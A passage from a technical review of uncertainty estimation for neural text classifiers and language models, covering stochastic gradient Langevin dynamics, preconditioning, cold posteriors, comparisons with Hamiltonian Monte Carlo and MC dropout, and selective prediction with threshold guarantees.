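With V = 10, a step size of 0.1 gives 1.58, more than half as much again as the correct variance. Smaller steps repair most of the damage:

| Step size | Exact gradients | Minibatch gradients, V = 10 | Minibatch gradients, no added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 1.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 1.0005 | 1.006 | 0.005 |

The last column describes ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Its weights also fluctuate, but the fluctuations shrink to zero as the step size η does. In SGLD, the variance of the added noise is proportional to η and the variance of the minibatch noise is proportional to η², so the added noise dominates when the steps are small.

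Welling and Teh therefore decrease the step size towards zero under two conditions. The sum of all step sizes must be infinite, so that the weights can reach any region from any starting point. The sum of the squared step sizes must be finite, which limits the total minibatch noise. A schedule such as a(b + t)^(−γ), with γ above 0.5 and at most 1, meets both conditions. *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics* (2021) notes that practitioners often disregard this requirement. Welling and Teh also suggest keeping the step size constant once it is small enough, which leaves a permanent error like those in the table but prevents the sampler from becoming extremely slow.

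Small steps explore the posterior slowly. Welling and Teh estimate that crossing it at a safe step size takes on the order of N/n steps, or one pass through the data, and concede that the method is "not a silver bullet". Their demonstration used a model with two parameters, 100 data points and a posterior with two peaks. The samples matched the true posterior closely after 10,000 passes, or a million steps. An LSTM, by contrast, may have millions of weights and train for only a few dozen passes.

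The noise is easy to scale wrongly because deep-learning software usually averages the loss over texts instead of summing it. *Natural Langevin Dynamics for Neural Networks* (Marceau-Caron and Ollivier, 2017) gives the update for averaged gradients, with a noise variance of 2η/N. With N = 10,000 texts and a step size η of 0.1, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.0045. Forgetting to divide by N would raise this to 0.45 and probably wreck the network, while dividing by N twice would lower it to 0.000045, which is hard to tell from no noise.

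### Burn-in and thinning

The early weight settings in a chain depend heavily on its starting point. If the Gaussian example starts at θ = 10 with a step size of 0.1, the expected value of θ is still 3.5 after ten steps and falls to 0.05 after fifty. Burn-in means discarding these early settings.

Neighbouring settings are also correlated, so they carry less information than independent samples. In the example, the correlation is 0.9 between successive steps and 0.35 between settings ten steps apart. In *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) measure this loss by the effective sample size, which is the number of steps divided by 1 plus twice the sum of the correlations at all distances. Here the divisor is 19, so 1,900 steps after burn-in are equivalent to 100 independent samples. With a step size of 0.01, the divisor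 is 199. The smaller step gives a more accurate variance in the long run but needs about ten times as many steps to reach the same effective sample size.

Thinning means saving only every k-th setting. Keeping every tenth of the 1,900 settings leaves 190, which are still equivalent to 92 independent samples. Each saved setting is a complete network that must be stored and run on each new text, so thinning cuts the storage and computation needed for prediction by 90%, with a small loss of precision.

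### Why LSTMs need preconditioning

One step size rarely suits all the weights of a network. For example, two weights might have independent Gaussian posteriors with variances of 1 and 0.01. At the same distance from the peak, the gradient for the second weight is 100 times as steep, so a step size of 0.1 would make that weight overshoot the peak by more each time. A step size of 0.001 works for the second weight, although the variance of its samples is 5% too high. The first weight then needs about 2,000 steps for each independent sample, compared with 19 at a step size of 0.1.

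A preconditioner gives every weight its own step size. With G = 1 for the first weight, G = 0.01 for the second and η = 0.1, the update

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηG ∇U(θ_t) + √(2ηG) ξ_t

makes both weights explore their posteriors at the same rate. The gradient and the noise variance must have the same factor, as Marceau-Caron and Ollivier stress. Scaling only the gradient would give the second weight a variance of 1.05, over a hundred times too large.

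LSTMs are prone to such differences because they apply the same recurrent weights at every word. Over twenty words, a signal multiplied by 1.1 at each word grows to 6.7 times its original size, while one multiplied by 0.9 shrinks to 0.12 times. Some weights therefore affect the loss far more than others. *Scalable Bayesian Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks for Language Modeling* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2016) also mentions saddle points, flat regions where plain SGLD moves slowly.

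Nobody knows the right factors in advance, so Li and colleagues estimate them during training, as the optimiser RMSprop does. Preconditioned SGLD (pSGLD) keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, weighting the old average 99% and the new value 1%, and sets G to one over the square root of that average. A tiny constant prevents division by zero. This only partly evens out the curvature. For the two weights above, typical gradients are 1 and 10, so G would be 1 and 0.1, which reduces a hundredfold difference in curvature to a tenfold one.

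A preconditioner that changes with the weights strictly requires an extra correction term. Li and colleagues drop it to save computation and prove that the resulting error is small when the running average changes slowly.

A comparison in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent With Matrix-Valued Kernels* (2019) supports preconditioning for recurrent text models. Preconditioning lowered the sentence classification error of a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, on all four datasets, for example from 20.5% to 19.8% on film reviews and from 18.7% to 17.5% on customer reviews. However, the experiment sampled only the output layer's weights, so it provides little evidence about the recurrent weights, where the case for preconditioning is strongest.

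Algorithm 1 in Gan and colleagues' paper, which describes pSGLD, has a sign error that anyone implementing it must correct. They define the objective as the negative log posterior, but the algorithm adds its gradient to the weights instead of subtracting it. In the Gaussian example, this would multiply the weight by more than 1 at every step and make it diverge. Li and colleagues' version also has a plus sign, but correctly, because it uses the gradient of the log posterior. Gan and colleagues' formula for plain SGLD has the correct minus sign, so the error is probably only in the text and not in the experiments.

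An error in the code of Li and colleagues is more serious. Marceau-Caron and Ollivier could not reproduce their good results on handwritten digits and found that the code divided the noise variance by the number of training images twice. With 60,000 images, this made the variance 60,000 times too small, so the program was in effect an optimiser that averaged its own iterates. With the correct noise, pSGLD classified 98.17% of test digits correctly, compared with 98.24% for plain SGD and 98.61% for dropout.

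Chunyuan Li and Changyou Chen also took part in the LSTM experiments, so the noise level there is worth checking, although their involvement doesn't prove that the LSTM code had the same fault. The listed step size for one dataset is 1, which under the printed formula would add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to every weight at every step. A step size of 1 makes sense only for averaged gradients, where the correct noise depends on the division by N that went wrong in the digit experiments.

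### Gan and colleagues' language models

Gan and colleagues describe their study as the first to train recurrent networks with this family of samplers. Their main test was the Penn Treebank, with two-layer LSTMs of 200, 650 and 1,500 units per layer. They trained for 40 passes through the data, discarded the first four as burn-in and saved the weights every half pass after that, which gave 72 networks. On this dataset they used SGLD without preconditioning.

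They trained each LSTM in two ways. With successive minibatches, the text runs on from one minibatch to the next and the LSTM keeps its hidden state. With random minibatches, the hidden state starts from zero each time. These are the test perplexities:

| Minibatches | Method | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | SGD | 123.85 | 126.31 | 130.25 |
| Random | SGD with dropout | 136.39 | 100.12 | 97.65 |
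| Random | SGLD | 117.36 | 109.14 | 105.86 |
| Random | SGLD with dropout | 139.54 | 99.58 | 94.03 |
| Successive | SGD | 113.45 | 123.14 | 127.68 |
| Successive | SGD with dropout | 117.85 | 84.60 | 80.85 |
| Successive | SGLD | 108.61 | 121.16 | 131.40 |
| Successive | SGLD with dropout | 125.44 | 82.71 | 78.91 |

SGLD alone beat SGD in five of the six settings, although Gan and colleagues write that sampling "consistently outperforms" optimisation. It was worse on the large LSTM with successive minibatches, at 131.40 against 127.68 for SGD. Adding dropout to SGLD brought the figure in that setting down to 78.91. SGLD with dropout was the best method on both larger LSTMs with either kind of minibatch, but the worst on the small LSTM.

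Dropout reduced perplexity on the large LSTM with successive minibatches by 47 points, and SGLD reduced it by a further 2. The comparison behind those 2 points is unequal because SGLD averages many networks, while SGD with dropout uses one. Zaremba and colleagues gained nearly 5 points by averaging only two separately trained large LSTMs.

Gan and colleagues suggest that SGLD alone may inject too little noise for large networks and that dropout supplies more. The extra noise may help against overfitting, but it doesn't fit the Bayesian reading of SGLD, in which the posterior determines the noise. Adding dropout changes the distribution that the sampler explores. Gan and colleagues interpret the combination as sampling from the posterior of a mixture of networks, with the dropout rate controlling the mixture.

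Perplexity stabilized with 20 samples when the averaged networks were spread evenly over the whole run, 30 when averaging started from the earliest networks, and 60 when it started from the latest. Gan and colleagues also mention that single samples showed overfitting, which averaging reduced. If the chain had reached its long-run distribution, late samples would on average be no worse than earlier ones, so 40 passes were probably too few to reach it.

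Wherever the samples come from, the perplexity of their averaged probabilities can never exceed the geometric mean of their separate perplexities. On the test sentence "the new york stock exchange did not fall apart", three samples had perplexities of 25.55, 22.24 and 29.83, with a geometric mean of 25.7. Averaging their probabilities gave a perplexity of 21.98, slightly better than the best of the three.

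### Sentence classification and running time

For sentence classification, Gan and colleagues used pSGLD with a single-layer LSTM of 400 units that reads in both directions. They trained for 20 passes, discarded the first and saved one network after each of the others, 19 in all. The tasks were to judge film reviews (MR), customer reviews (CR) and short opinion phrases (MPQA) as positive or negative, to separate subjective from objective sentences (SUBJ), and to sort questions into six types (TREC). The table gives the percentage of errors:

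| Method | MR | CR | SUBJ | MPQA | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSprop | 21.86 | 20.20 | 8.13 | 10.60 | 8.14 |
| RMSprop with ordinary dropout | 20.52 | 19.57 | 7.24 | 10.66 | 7.48 |
| RMSprop with recurrent dropout | 20.22 | 19.29 | 7.52 | 10.59 | 7.34 |
| pSGLD | 20.36 | 18.72 | 7.00 | 10.54 | 7.48 |
| pSGLD with ordinary dropout | 19.33 | 18.18 | 6.61 | 10.22 | 6.88 |

Combining pSGLD with dropout gave the lowest error on all five datasets. By itself, pSGLD was about as good as recurrent dropout (Gal and Ghahramani's scheme with shared masks), which had lower error on MR and TREC but higher error on the other three. Most of the differences are no larger than the standard deviations between test splits or runs, which range from about 0.5 to 1.9 points, so the consistent order of the methods is better evidence than any single difference.

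Gan and colleagues measured running times on a third task, writing captions for the 31,000 photographs of the Flickr30k collection. Training took 20,324 seconds with pSGLD, 62% longer than the 12,578 seconds with RMSprop and dropout, though they call the increase small. Testing took 5.4 times as long, at 7,047 seconds against 1,311, because pSGLD averages several networks. Caption perplexity was better with pSGLD, at 15.61 against 18.05 with RMSprop and dropout. Adding dropout to pSGLD raised perplexity to 17.05 on this dataset.

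### How much the noise contributes

SGLD differs from ordinary training in two ways: it adds noise, and it averages saved networks. Gan and colleagues tested each change by itself on TREC and on the Penn Treebank with the small LSTM:

| Version | TREC, error (%) | Penn Treebank, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| RMSprop, final network | 8.14 | 120.45 |
| Noise only, final network | 8.34 | 122.14 |
| Averaging only, no added noise | 7.54 | 114.86 |
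| pSGLD, noise and averaging | 7.48 | 109.44 |

Noise made the final network slightly worse on both tasks. On TREC, averaging ordinary RMSprop iterates gave nearly all of the improvement, with an error of 7.54% against 7.48% for pSGLD, a difference of less than one question per run on the 500-question test set. On the Penn Treebank, averaging alone gained 5.6 points and adding noise gained another 5.4, presumably because noisier networks make more varied errors, which cancel out better.

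Gan and colleagues conclude that both parts are crucial. The Penn Treebank result supports this conclusion, but the TREC result suggests that a user could get the same accuracy by saving a few checkpoints of an ordinary training run. Neither result shows whether the noise improves uncertainty estimates. Testing that would require comparing how much the networks disagree on right answers with how much they disagree on wrong ones.

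### Tests of the uncertainty itself

Gan and colleagues measured accuracy, perplexity and caption quality. Their evidence on uncertainty consists of two TREC questions, "What does cc in engines mean?" and "What does a defibrillator do?", which they picked because the predictions of 20 sampled networks varied widely. In both cases the classifier gave a wrong question type a higher probability than the correct one, and the wrong type's probability also varied more between samples.

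Gan and colleagues propose passing such questions to a person, or choosing the type with the lower standard deviation when two types have similar average probabilities. The second rule could not work with only two labels, because their probabilities sum to 1 and so always have the same standard deviation. Two chosen examples are not enough to establish whether disagreement predicts errors in general, and Gan and colleagues leave "a more rigorous usage of the uncertainty information" to future work.

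Hamid and Friedberg (2018), in *Reliable uncertainty estimate for antibiotic resistance classification with Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, tested SGLD on protein sequences, which an LSTM reads one amino acid at a time. They trained two networks to recognise 15 classes of antibiotic resistance, one with SGLD and one with the common optimiser Adam. They then gave both networks 67 proteins from resistance classes left out of training and about 19,000 human genes unrelated to resistance. The SGLD network's confidence on these unfamiliar sequences centred on about 0.5, while the Adam network's confidence was very high for most of them.

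This behaviour is desirable, but the comparison doesn't show that SGLD caused it. The SGLD network had one LSTM layer, while the Adam network had three bidirectional ones. The SGLD network was also less accurate on familiar sequences, with an F1 score of 0.91 against 0.96, and a weaker classifier may be less confident about everything. Hamid and Friedberg plot confidence only for the unfamiliar sequences, so their results don't show how well a confidence threshold would separate them from the familiar ones.

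Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, used stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a relative of SGLD with momentum, to train a recurrent model that classified film reviews using convolutional layers and an LSTM. Sampling gave a clearly lower test loss than the single most probable weight setting, and several chains run in parallel did slightly better than one long chain. Test loss reflects the quality of the predicted probabilities as well as the correctness of the labels, so this is indirect evidence of better uncertainty. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) examined the separate question of whether such chains come close to the true posterior, using a far longer sampling run on a model of the same type.

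The number of chains mattered more when Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of Llama 3, a transformer with 8 billion parameters, on science textbooks. They then compared its uncertainty on science statements in English and the same statements in Samoan. With ten parallel chains, model uncertainty separated the two languages with a ROC AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the total uncertainty of a model trained by SGD. A single chain did not improve the estimate of model uncertainty. Duffield and colleagues suspect that it stayed around one peak of the posterior, so its samples were too similar to give different predictions. Ten chains amount to ten training runs, which loses the main computational saving of a single-run method.

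Sahin, Kaya and colleagues compared plain SGLD directly with the other methods in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, also a transformer, on multiple-choice science questions, and trained only small matrices added to the network. Each sampling method averaged ten predictions per question:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy | ECE |
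|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.40 | 0.617 | 0.070 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.40 | 0.293 | 0.031 |
| MC dropout | 91.25 | 0.545 | 0.066 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.60 | 0.459 | 0.058 |
| SGLD | 86.65 | 0.370 | 0.045 |
| Robust version of SGLD | 92.05 | 0.264 | 0.030 |

Plain SGLD was better calibrated than MC dropout and the deep ensemble, but its error rate on the questions was almost 5 percentage points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning. Minibatch noise may be part of the reason. Sahin and colleagues found that the gradient errors resembled draws from a distribution with infinite variance and grew with distance from the final weights. The usual argument for small steps assumes that the variance V is finite. If it isn't, rare minibatches can move the weights far off course even when the steps are small.

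Their robust version limits the damage by taking the geometric median of three minibatch gradients, a kind of average that a single extreme value cannot shift far. It then adds a fourth gradient's deviation from that median, capped at a maximum length. This version had the best accuracy and cross-entropy in the table. However, these experiments replaced the plain gradient step with the optimiser AdamW, which the convergence proofs do not cover, so the samples may not follow the posterior. Temperature scaling had practically the same ECE with a single forward pass per question.

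## How closely the sampled models match the Bayesian posterior

MC dropout and SGLD are two different ways to approximate the posterior p(θ | D). Researchers can compute this posterior exactly on a few small problems, and they have used an enormous amount of computation to sample it for one LSTM that classifies film reviews. Both methods can be checked against these results.

### Dropout and the amount of data

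A posterior normally narrows as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the dropout distribution need not. Suppose one copies every training text a thousand times. The average loss is the same function of the weights as before, so training ends at the same weights, and random masks give the same spread of predictions. Bayes' rule would count the copies as new evidence. (Gal and Ghahramani's derivation also reduces weight decay as the dataset grows, which would change the weights a little, but the dropout rate stays where it was.)

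The three researchers call their lemma "somewhat contrived", but fresh data lead to the same problem. Suppose a restaurant's reviews average 4 stars with a standard deviation of 1, and a model has to estimate the average from N reviews. With a flat prior, the posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√N. Now let a network estimate it as the sum of 100 weights, keeping each with probability 0.9. Training makes the weights equal, at about 0.044, and the sum then varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.13, whatever N is:

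| Reviews | Posterior | Dropout at a rate of 10% | Rate that would match the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.06% |

Tuning the dropout rate on held-out data, or learning it along with the weights, can correct the overall spread, as the last column shows. But the same rate applies to every input, while the right amount of spread differs between inputs. A rate fitted on ordinary held-out reviews may be far too low for reviews in an unfamiliar dialect, as may a temperature fitted to the logits.

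Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether the spread varies between inputs as it should. They drew 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, a sine wave plus a random quadratic, and left a gap in the middle of the range. They fitted a small network with 15% dropout to these points, along with two Bayesian models for comparison: a network whose weights they sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (described below), and a Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution directly on functions.

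Both Bayesian models gave wider 95% intervals in the gap and beyond the outermost points. The dropout network's interval had roughly the same width everywhere. In a second test with two-dimensional inputs, the dropout network made large errors in a hole in the data, and its variance was no higher there than elsewhere. Pooling dropout networks from several random seeds produced the widening that the single network lacked, but it required several training runs.

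Djupskås and colleagues also object that the dropout variance did not match the noise in the data, even after they tuned the regularisation. This objection is weaker, because Gal and Ghahramani account for noise with a separate constant, not with the spread of predictions across dropout masks. But that constant widens the interval equally everywhere, so it could not have fixed the gap.

These were small regression problems rather than text tasks. In a transformer, dropout acts at dozens of places, and its effect may vary more from one input to the next. Shelmanov and colleagues' gains in detecting ELECTRA's errors suggest that it does. Still, the method does not guarantee that predictions will vary more where training data are missing.

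### Cold posteriors

SGLD avoids Osband's objection because its gradient comes from the summed loss, which grows with the dataset, while the added noise does not, so more data keeps the sampled weights closer to the posterior's peak. The doubts about SGLD are whether an SGLD chain reaches the posterior in practice and whether the posterior itself predicts well.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from

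p_T(θ | D) ∝ exp(−U(θ)/T)

at a range of temperatures T. This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, not on the logits. At T = 1 the formula gives the true posterior. At T = 0.1 it gives the posterior one would get by counting every training text ten times, with the prior sharpened to match. Distributions with T below 1 are called cold posteriors.

Their text model was a CNN-LSTM, with convolutional layers followed by an LSTM. It classified IMDB reviews, cut to 100 tokens, as positive or negative. They trained it on 20,000 reviews using a method related to SGLD that adds momentum, preconditioning and cyclical step sizes. Accuracy and cross-entropy were best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2, and cold posteriors also improved the ECE.

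At T = 1, the true posterior, the averaged prediction was worse than that of a single network trained by SGD. The comparison favored SGD because its result came from the epoch that scored best on the test set, but this does not explain why cold posteriors (T < 1) predicted better than the true one.

If the prior and the model are right, the true posterior (T = 1) should give the best predictions on average, so Wenzel and colleagues looked for a reason it did not. They checked that the sampler's momentum followed the distribution that theory requires. They also varied the minibatch size, and a temperature T below 1 predicted best at every size. T = 1 still predicted worse when they extrapolated to an infinite number of samples.

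On tiny networks with artificial data constructed so that T = 1 is best, their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They came to suspect the prior, a standard Gaussian on every weight, partly because predictions at T = 1 deteriorated faster than those of SGD with few IMDB reviews.

Some earlier work had used cold posteriors by accident. Wenzel and colleagues list the original pSGLD study as sampling at T = 1/√N because of a coding error. Based on Marceau-Caron and Ollivier's account of that error, the temperature was even lower, 1/N.

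### A reference for the film reviews

Izmailov and three colleagues reached a different conclusion a year later in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives the weights a random push and simulates their motion over the surface U, like a ball rolling without friction. After many small steps, a test corrects the error from the finite step size by accepting or rejecting the end point as the next sample. Each step used the gradient on the whole training set, which avoided minibatch noise.

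For the CNN-LSTM, each sample took 24,836 steps. Three chains produced 1,200 samples after burn-in, which required about 30 million passes through the training data, compared with 10,000 for each SGLD chain. Nobody can prove that such a run has covered the whole posterior. The chains' predictions differed clearly on only 2% of test inputs, though some of the weights agreed less closely.

At T = 1, HMC had better accuracy and cross-entropy on IMDB than SGD, SGLD or an ensemble of 50 networks, with a similar ECE. In a separate comparison of temperatures from 0.03 to 10, T = 1 was best for accuracy and cross-entropy, though colder posteriors had a slightly lower ECE. Izmailov and colleagues also reran the earlier study's own code with its default settings. The IMDB results at T = 1 were:

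| Run | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Wenzel and colleagues, as reported | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| The same code, rerun | 0.855 | 0.35 |
| HMC, one chain of 80 samples | 0.866 | 0.311 |

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation (training on flipped or cropped copies of images). Their experiments support this for image classification, but augmentation cannot explain the effect on the film reviews, because the earlier study used none there. For text, the rerun is stronger evidence because it removes most of the gap to HMC without changing the method. However, there is no figure for a cold posterior run with the same code, so a lower temperature might still have helped.

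Wenzel and colleagues also used a wider prior, with a variance of 1 for each weight, compared with 1/40 in the main HMC run. In a further test, HMC beat SGD at every prior variance, so the prior is unlikely to be the full explanation. Sampler error probably contributed. Large steps and minibatch noise both spread the samples too widely, and lowering the temperature T reduces the spread, so a cold posterior may partly offset the sampler's error.

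Duffield and colleagues later reran the comparison on IMDB with the 1/40 prior. Lowering the temperature T helped a lot with a Gaussian approximation of the posterior, but hardly at all with stochastic gradient sampling. This fits the view that the cold posterior effect comes mainly from crude approximations. When they ran several chains in parallel, predictions got worse as they lowered T towards 0, the limit at which the method becomes an ordinary deep ensemble.

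### Is SGLD closer to the posterior than an ensemble?

Izmailov and colleagues directly measured how closely other methods match HMC, but only on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Agreement is the share of test images to which a method gives the same label as HMC. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the method's class probabilities and HMC's, averaged over images, so lower is closer. For HMC itself, they compared one chain with the other two.

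| Method | Agreement (%) | Total variation | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 94.0 | 0.074 | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| SGLD | 91.5 | 0.110 | 89.3 | 78.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5 | 0.115 | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Gaussian variational inference | 88.8 | 0.136 | 86.5 | 75.4 |
| SGD | 85.5 | 0.190 | 83.4 | 71.0 |

SGLD and the ensemble came about equally close to the posterior, although only SGLD has a proof of convergence to it. The comparison did not include MC dropout. Like MC dropout, the variational method in the table searches a restricted family of distributions, but its family consists of Gaussians, so its result is weak evidence about dropout.

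### Step size, minibatches and the neighbourhood of a trained network

Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, measured how far SGLD misses when the exact answer is available. Their test was a linear regression with 20 weights and 1,000 data points, whose posterior is a known Gaussian. They compared SGLD with a sampler of their own, in which each weight moves up or down by a fixed distance √(2η) and the gradient only changes the odds:

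P(up) = ½ − ½ √(η/2) · ∂U/∂θ

With η = 0.02, the new sampler moves each weight up or down by 0.2 at every step. A gradient of 2 makes the probability of moving up 0.4, so the average move is −0.04, the same as an SGLD step without its noise. An unusual minibatch with a gradient of 1,000 would move an SGLD weight by about 20, whereas the new sampler would be certain to move the weight down, but still by only 0.2.

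The table gives the KL divergence between the true posterior and a Gaussian fitted to the samples, for two starting step sizes. Perfect samples would score about 0.055.

| Minibatch size | SGLD, 0.001 | SGLD, 0.0001 | Fixed moves, 0.001 | Fixed moves, 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19.89 | 0.48 | 6.06 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 2.44 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| 128 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 (all data) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

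SGLD can thus be accurate or useless on the same problem, depending on two settings. Fixed moves helped most with small minibatches and large steps. But on a logistic regression for breast cancer data, SGLD came closer than fixed moves to a reference sample when the step size was medium and minibatches had eight or more cases.

Mensch and colleagues also ran a test with OPT-350M, a transformer language model with 350 million parameters. They froze the transformer, fed its final vector for each IMDB review to a two-layer classifier, and sampled only the classifier's weights, so the experiment doesn't test the harder problem of sampling a whole language model. With small minibatches, SGLD lost accuracy and its cross-entropy rose, while fixed moves and a simple SGLD variant that caps the gradient part of each step stayed stable. At a step size 20 times larger, plain SGLD was unstable, and fixed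 moves gave better cross-entropy and calibration than the capped variant.

The theory is weaker for whole networks. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out that the standard convergence proofs for SGLD limit the gradient's growth, typically to no faster than linear in the distance from the peak. In a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by a series of matrices, the loss is a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers, so with three layers the gradient can grow as the fifth power of the distance. They argue for asking instead whether a sampler correctly explores the neighbourhood of a trained network.

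The benchmark measures how quickly the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε falls. For a single weight w with loss w², this volume is proportional to ε^(1/2). A loss of w⁴ is flatter near zero, so the volume shrinks more slowly, in proportion to ε^(1/4). The exponent is known exactly for deep linear networks and can also be estimated from the average loss of the samples, so a wrong estimate is evidence of a bad sampler. Among five samplers tested on networks of up to about 100 million parameters, SGLD with RMSprop preconditioning (pSGLD) was the most accurate.

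This supports pSGLD better than its original experiments did, though not on text. Local accuracy may also not be enough for uncertainty estimation, as Duffield and colleagues' single chain on Llama 3 suggests.

### Can a poor approximation still give a useful score?

An inaccurate approximation of the posterior can still help find errors, because that only requires a good ranking, and overstating every text's variance by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. An approximation does harm when its error differs from text to text, as with the dropout interval that failed to widen in the gap.

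A rough approximation to the posterior can also improve calibration. *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2019) compared three image classifiers with and without MC dropout on three datasets, and MC dropout lowered the ECE in seven of the nine cases. Averaging predictions over several passes can lower the ECE regardless of why the passes disagree.

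A better approximation to the posterior also doesn't ensure a better score. On corrupted photographs, HMC was almost 8 percentage points less accurate than SGLD, and no better than a single network trained by SGD. When Izmailov and colleagues used confidence to tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, HMC reached a ROC AUC of 0.88 and a deep ensemble reached 0.85. A method designed for the task, which isn't meant to sample the posterior, reached 0.99.

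## Selective prediction: deciding when not to answer

In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when its uncertainty score is below a threshold or, equivalently, when its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, and a person usually takes over. Only the score's ranking of the answers matters, so the score need not be calibrated.

### Choosing the threshold

To choose a threshold, one needs labelled texts that the classifier did not see in training. One sorts its answers to these texts by confidence, works out the error rate at each possible threshold, and picks the lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate. Suppose a review classifier gives these ten answers:

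| Confidence | Answer | Coverage with this threshold | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.93 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.84 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.77 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.62 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

For a target risk of at most 15%, the threshold is 0.77. A new review with a confidence of 0.80 gets an automatic label, and one with 0.60 goes to a person. Risk does not rise steadily as the threshold falls. Someone who lowered the threshold step by step and stopped at the first risk above 15% would end at 0.95, and the model would answer only three reviews in ten.

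If the person labels the other three reviews correctly, nine of the ten final labels are right. This 90% accuracy is higher than the classifier's 86% (six of seven) on the reviews it answers itself. Some of the improvement would come without any uncertainty score, because handing over three reviews at random would raise accuracy from 70% to 79% on average.

### A guarantee for the error rate

One error in seven answers is weak evidence that the risk is really 14%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the observed rate with an upper bound b. If the classifier answers n of the held-out examples and gets e of them wrong, b is the solution of

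Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^{n−j} = δ

The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. With n = 7, e = 1 and δ = 0.05, b is 0.52, so we cannot rule out that half of such answers are wrong. If the classifier made no errors in 299 answers, b would be 0.01.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one looks good by chance, so the bound has to account for the search. The algorithm uses binary search, starting with the threshold that answers half the examples. If the bound b is below the target risk, the algorithm lowers the threshold to answer more examples; otherwise, it raises the threshold. With 5,000 examples this takes 13 steps, and each step uses δ/13 in place of δ. Under the theorem, all 13 bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

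The published proof sketch has a gap. It treats each threshold as fixed in advance, but the search uses the same labels to choose the later ones. Fixing a list of candidate thresholds beforehand and dividing δ by its length would close the gap.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on photographs, with δ = 0.001. Their network for CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 6.5%. For a target error rate of 1%, the algorithm chose a threshold at which the network answered 78.6% of new images, with an error rate of 0.92% on those images. For a target of 5%, the network answered 96.0%, with an error rate of 4.86%.

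Geifman and El-Yaniv used softmax confidence for these tests because the variance across dropout passes did no better on CIFAR-10 and much worse on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, the error rate was 10% with softmax confidence and more than 20% with dropout. They applied dropout only in the last fully connected layer, which later failed when Shelmanov and colleagues tried it in transformers.

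The guarantee holds only if new texts come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Suppose the classifier gets 2% of the answered reviews in the held-out set wrong. A year later, half of the answered reviews are in an unfamiliar dialect, and the classifier gets 30% of those and 2% of the rest wrong. The error rate is now 16%, but b hasn't changed, because it is computed only from the old examples. Even without such a change in the texts, the guarantee covers only the average over all answered texts, so the error rate could be much higher on reviews from a small group of customers.

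### Distance from the training data

Softmax confidence can be very high on a text far from anything in the training set. A distance-based score measures this remoteness directly. Let h be the vector that summarises a text, μ_c the average vector of the training texts with label c, and Σ the covariance matrix of the training vectors. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is, in squared form,

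d(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training texts vary little. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 0.01, a deviation of half a unit from the centre adds 0.25 to the score in the first feature and 25 in the second. Computing the score requires one forward pass and the stored averages and covariance.

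Vazhentsev and colleagues compared this score with softmax confidence and MC dropout for two transformers, ELECTRA and the slightly larger DeBERTa (138 million parameters). They used the three classification tasks on which Shelmanov and colleagues had tested ELECTRA, and added a fourth task, marking names in news text (CoNLL-2003). They used a tenth of the training data for SST-2 and CoNLL-2003, and ran every experiment with six random seeds. MC dropout used twenty passes with all dropout layers on.

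They also tried changes to training:

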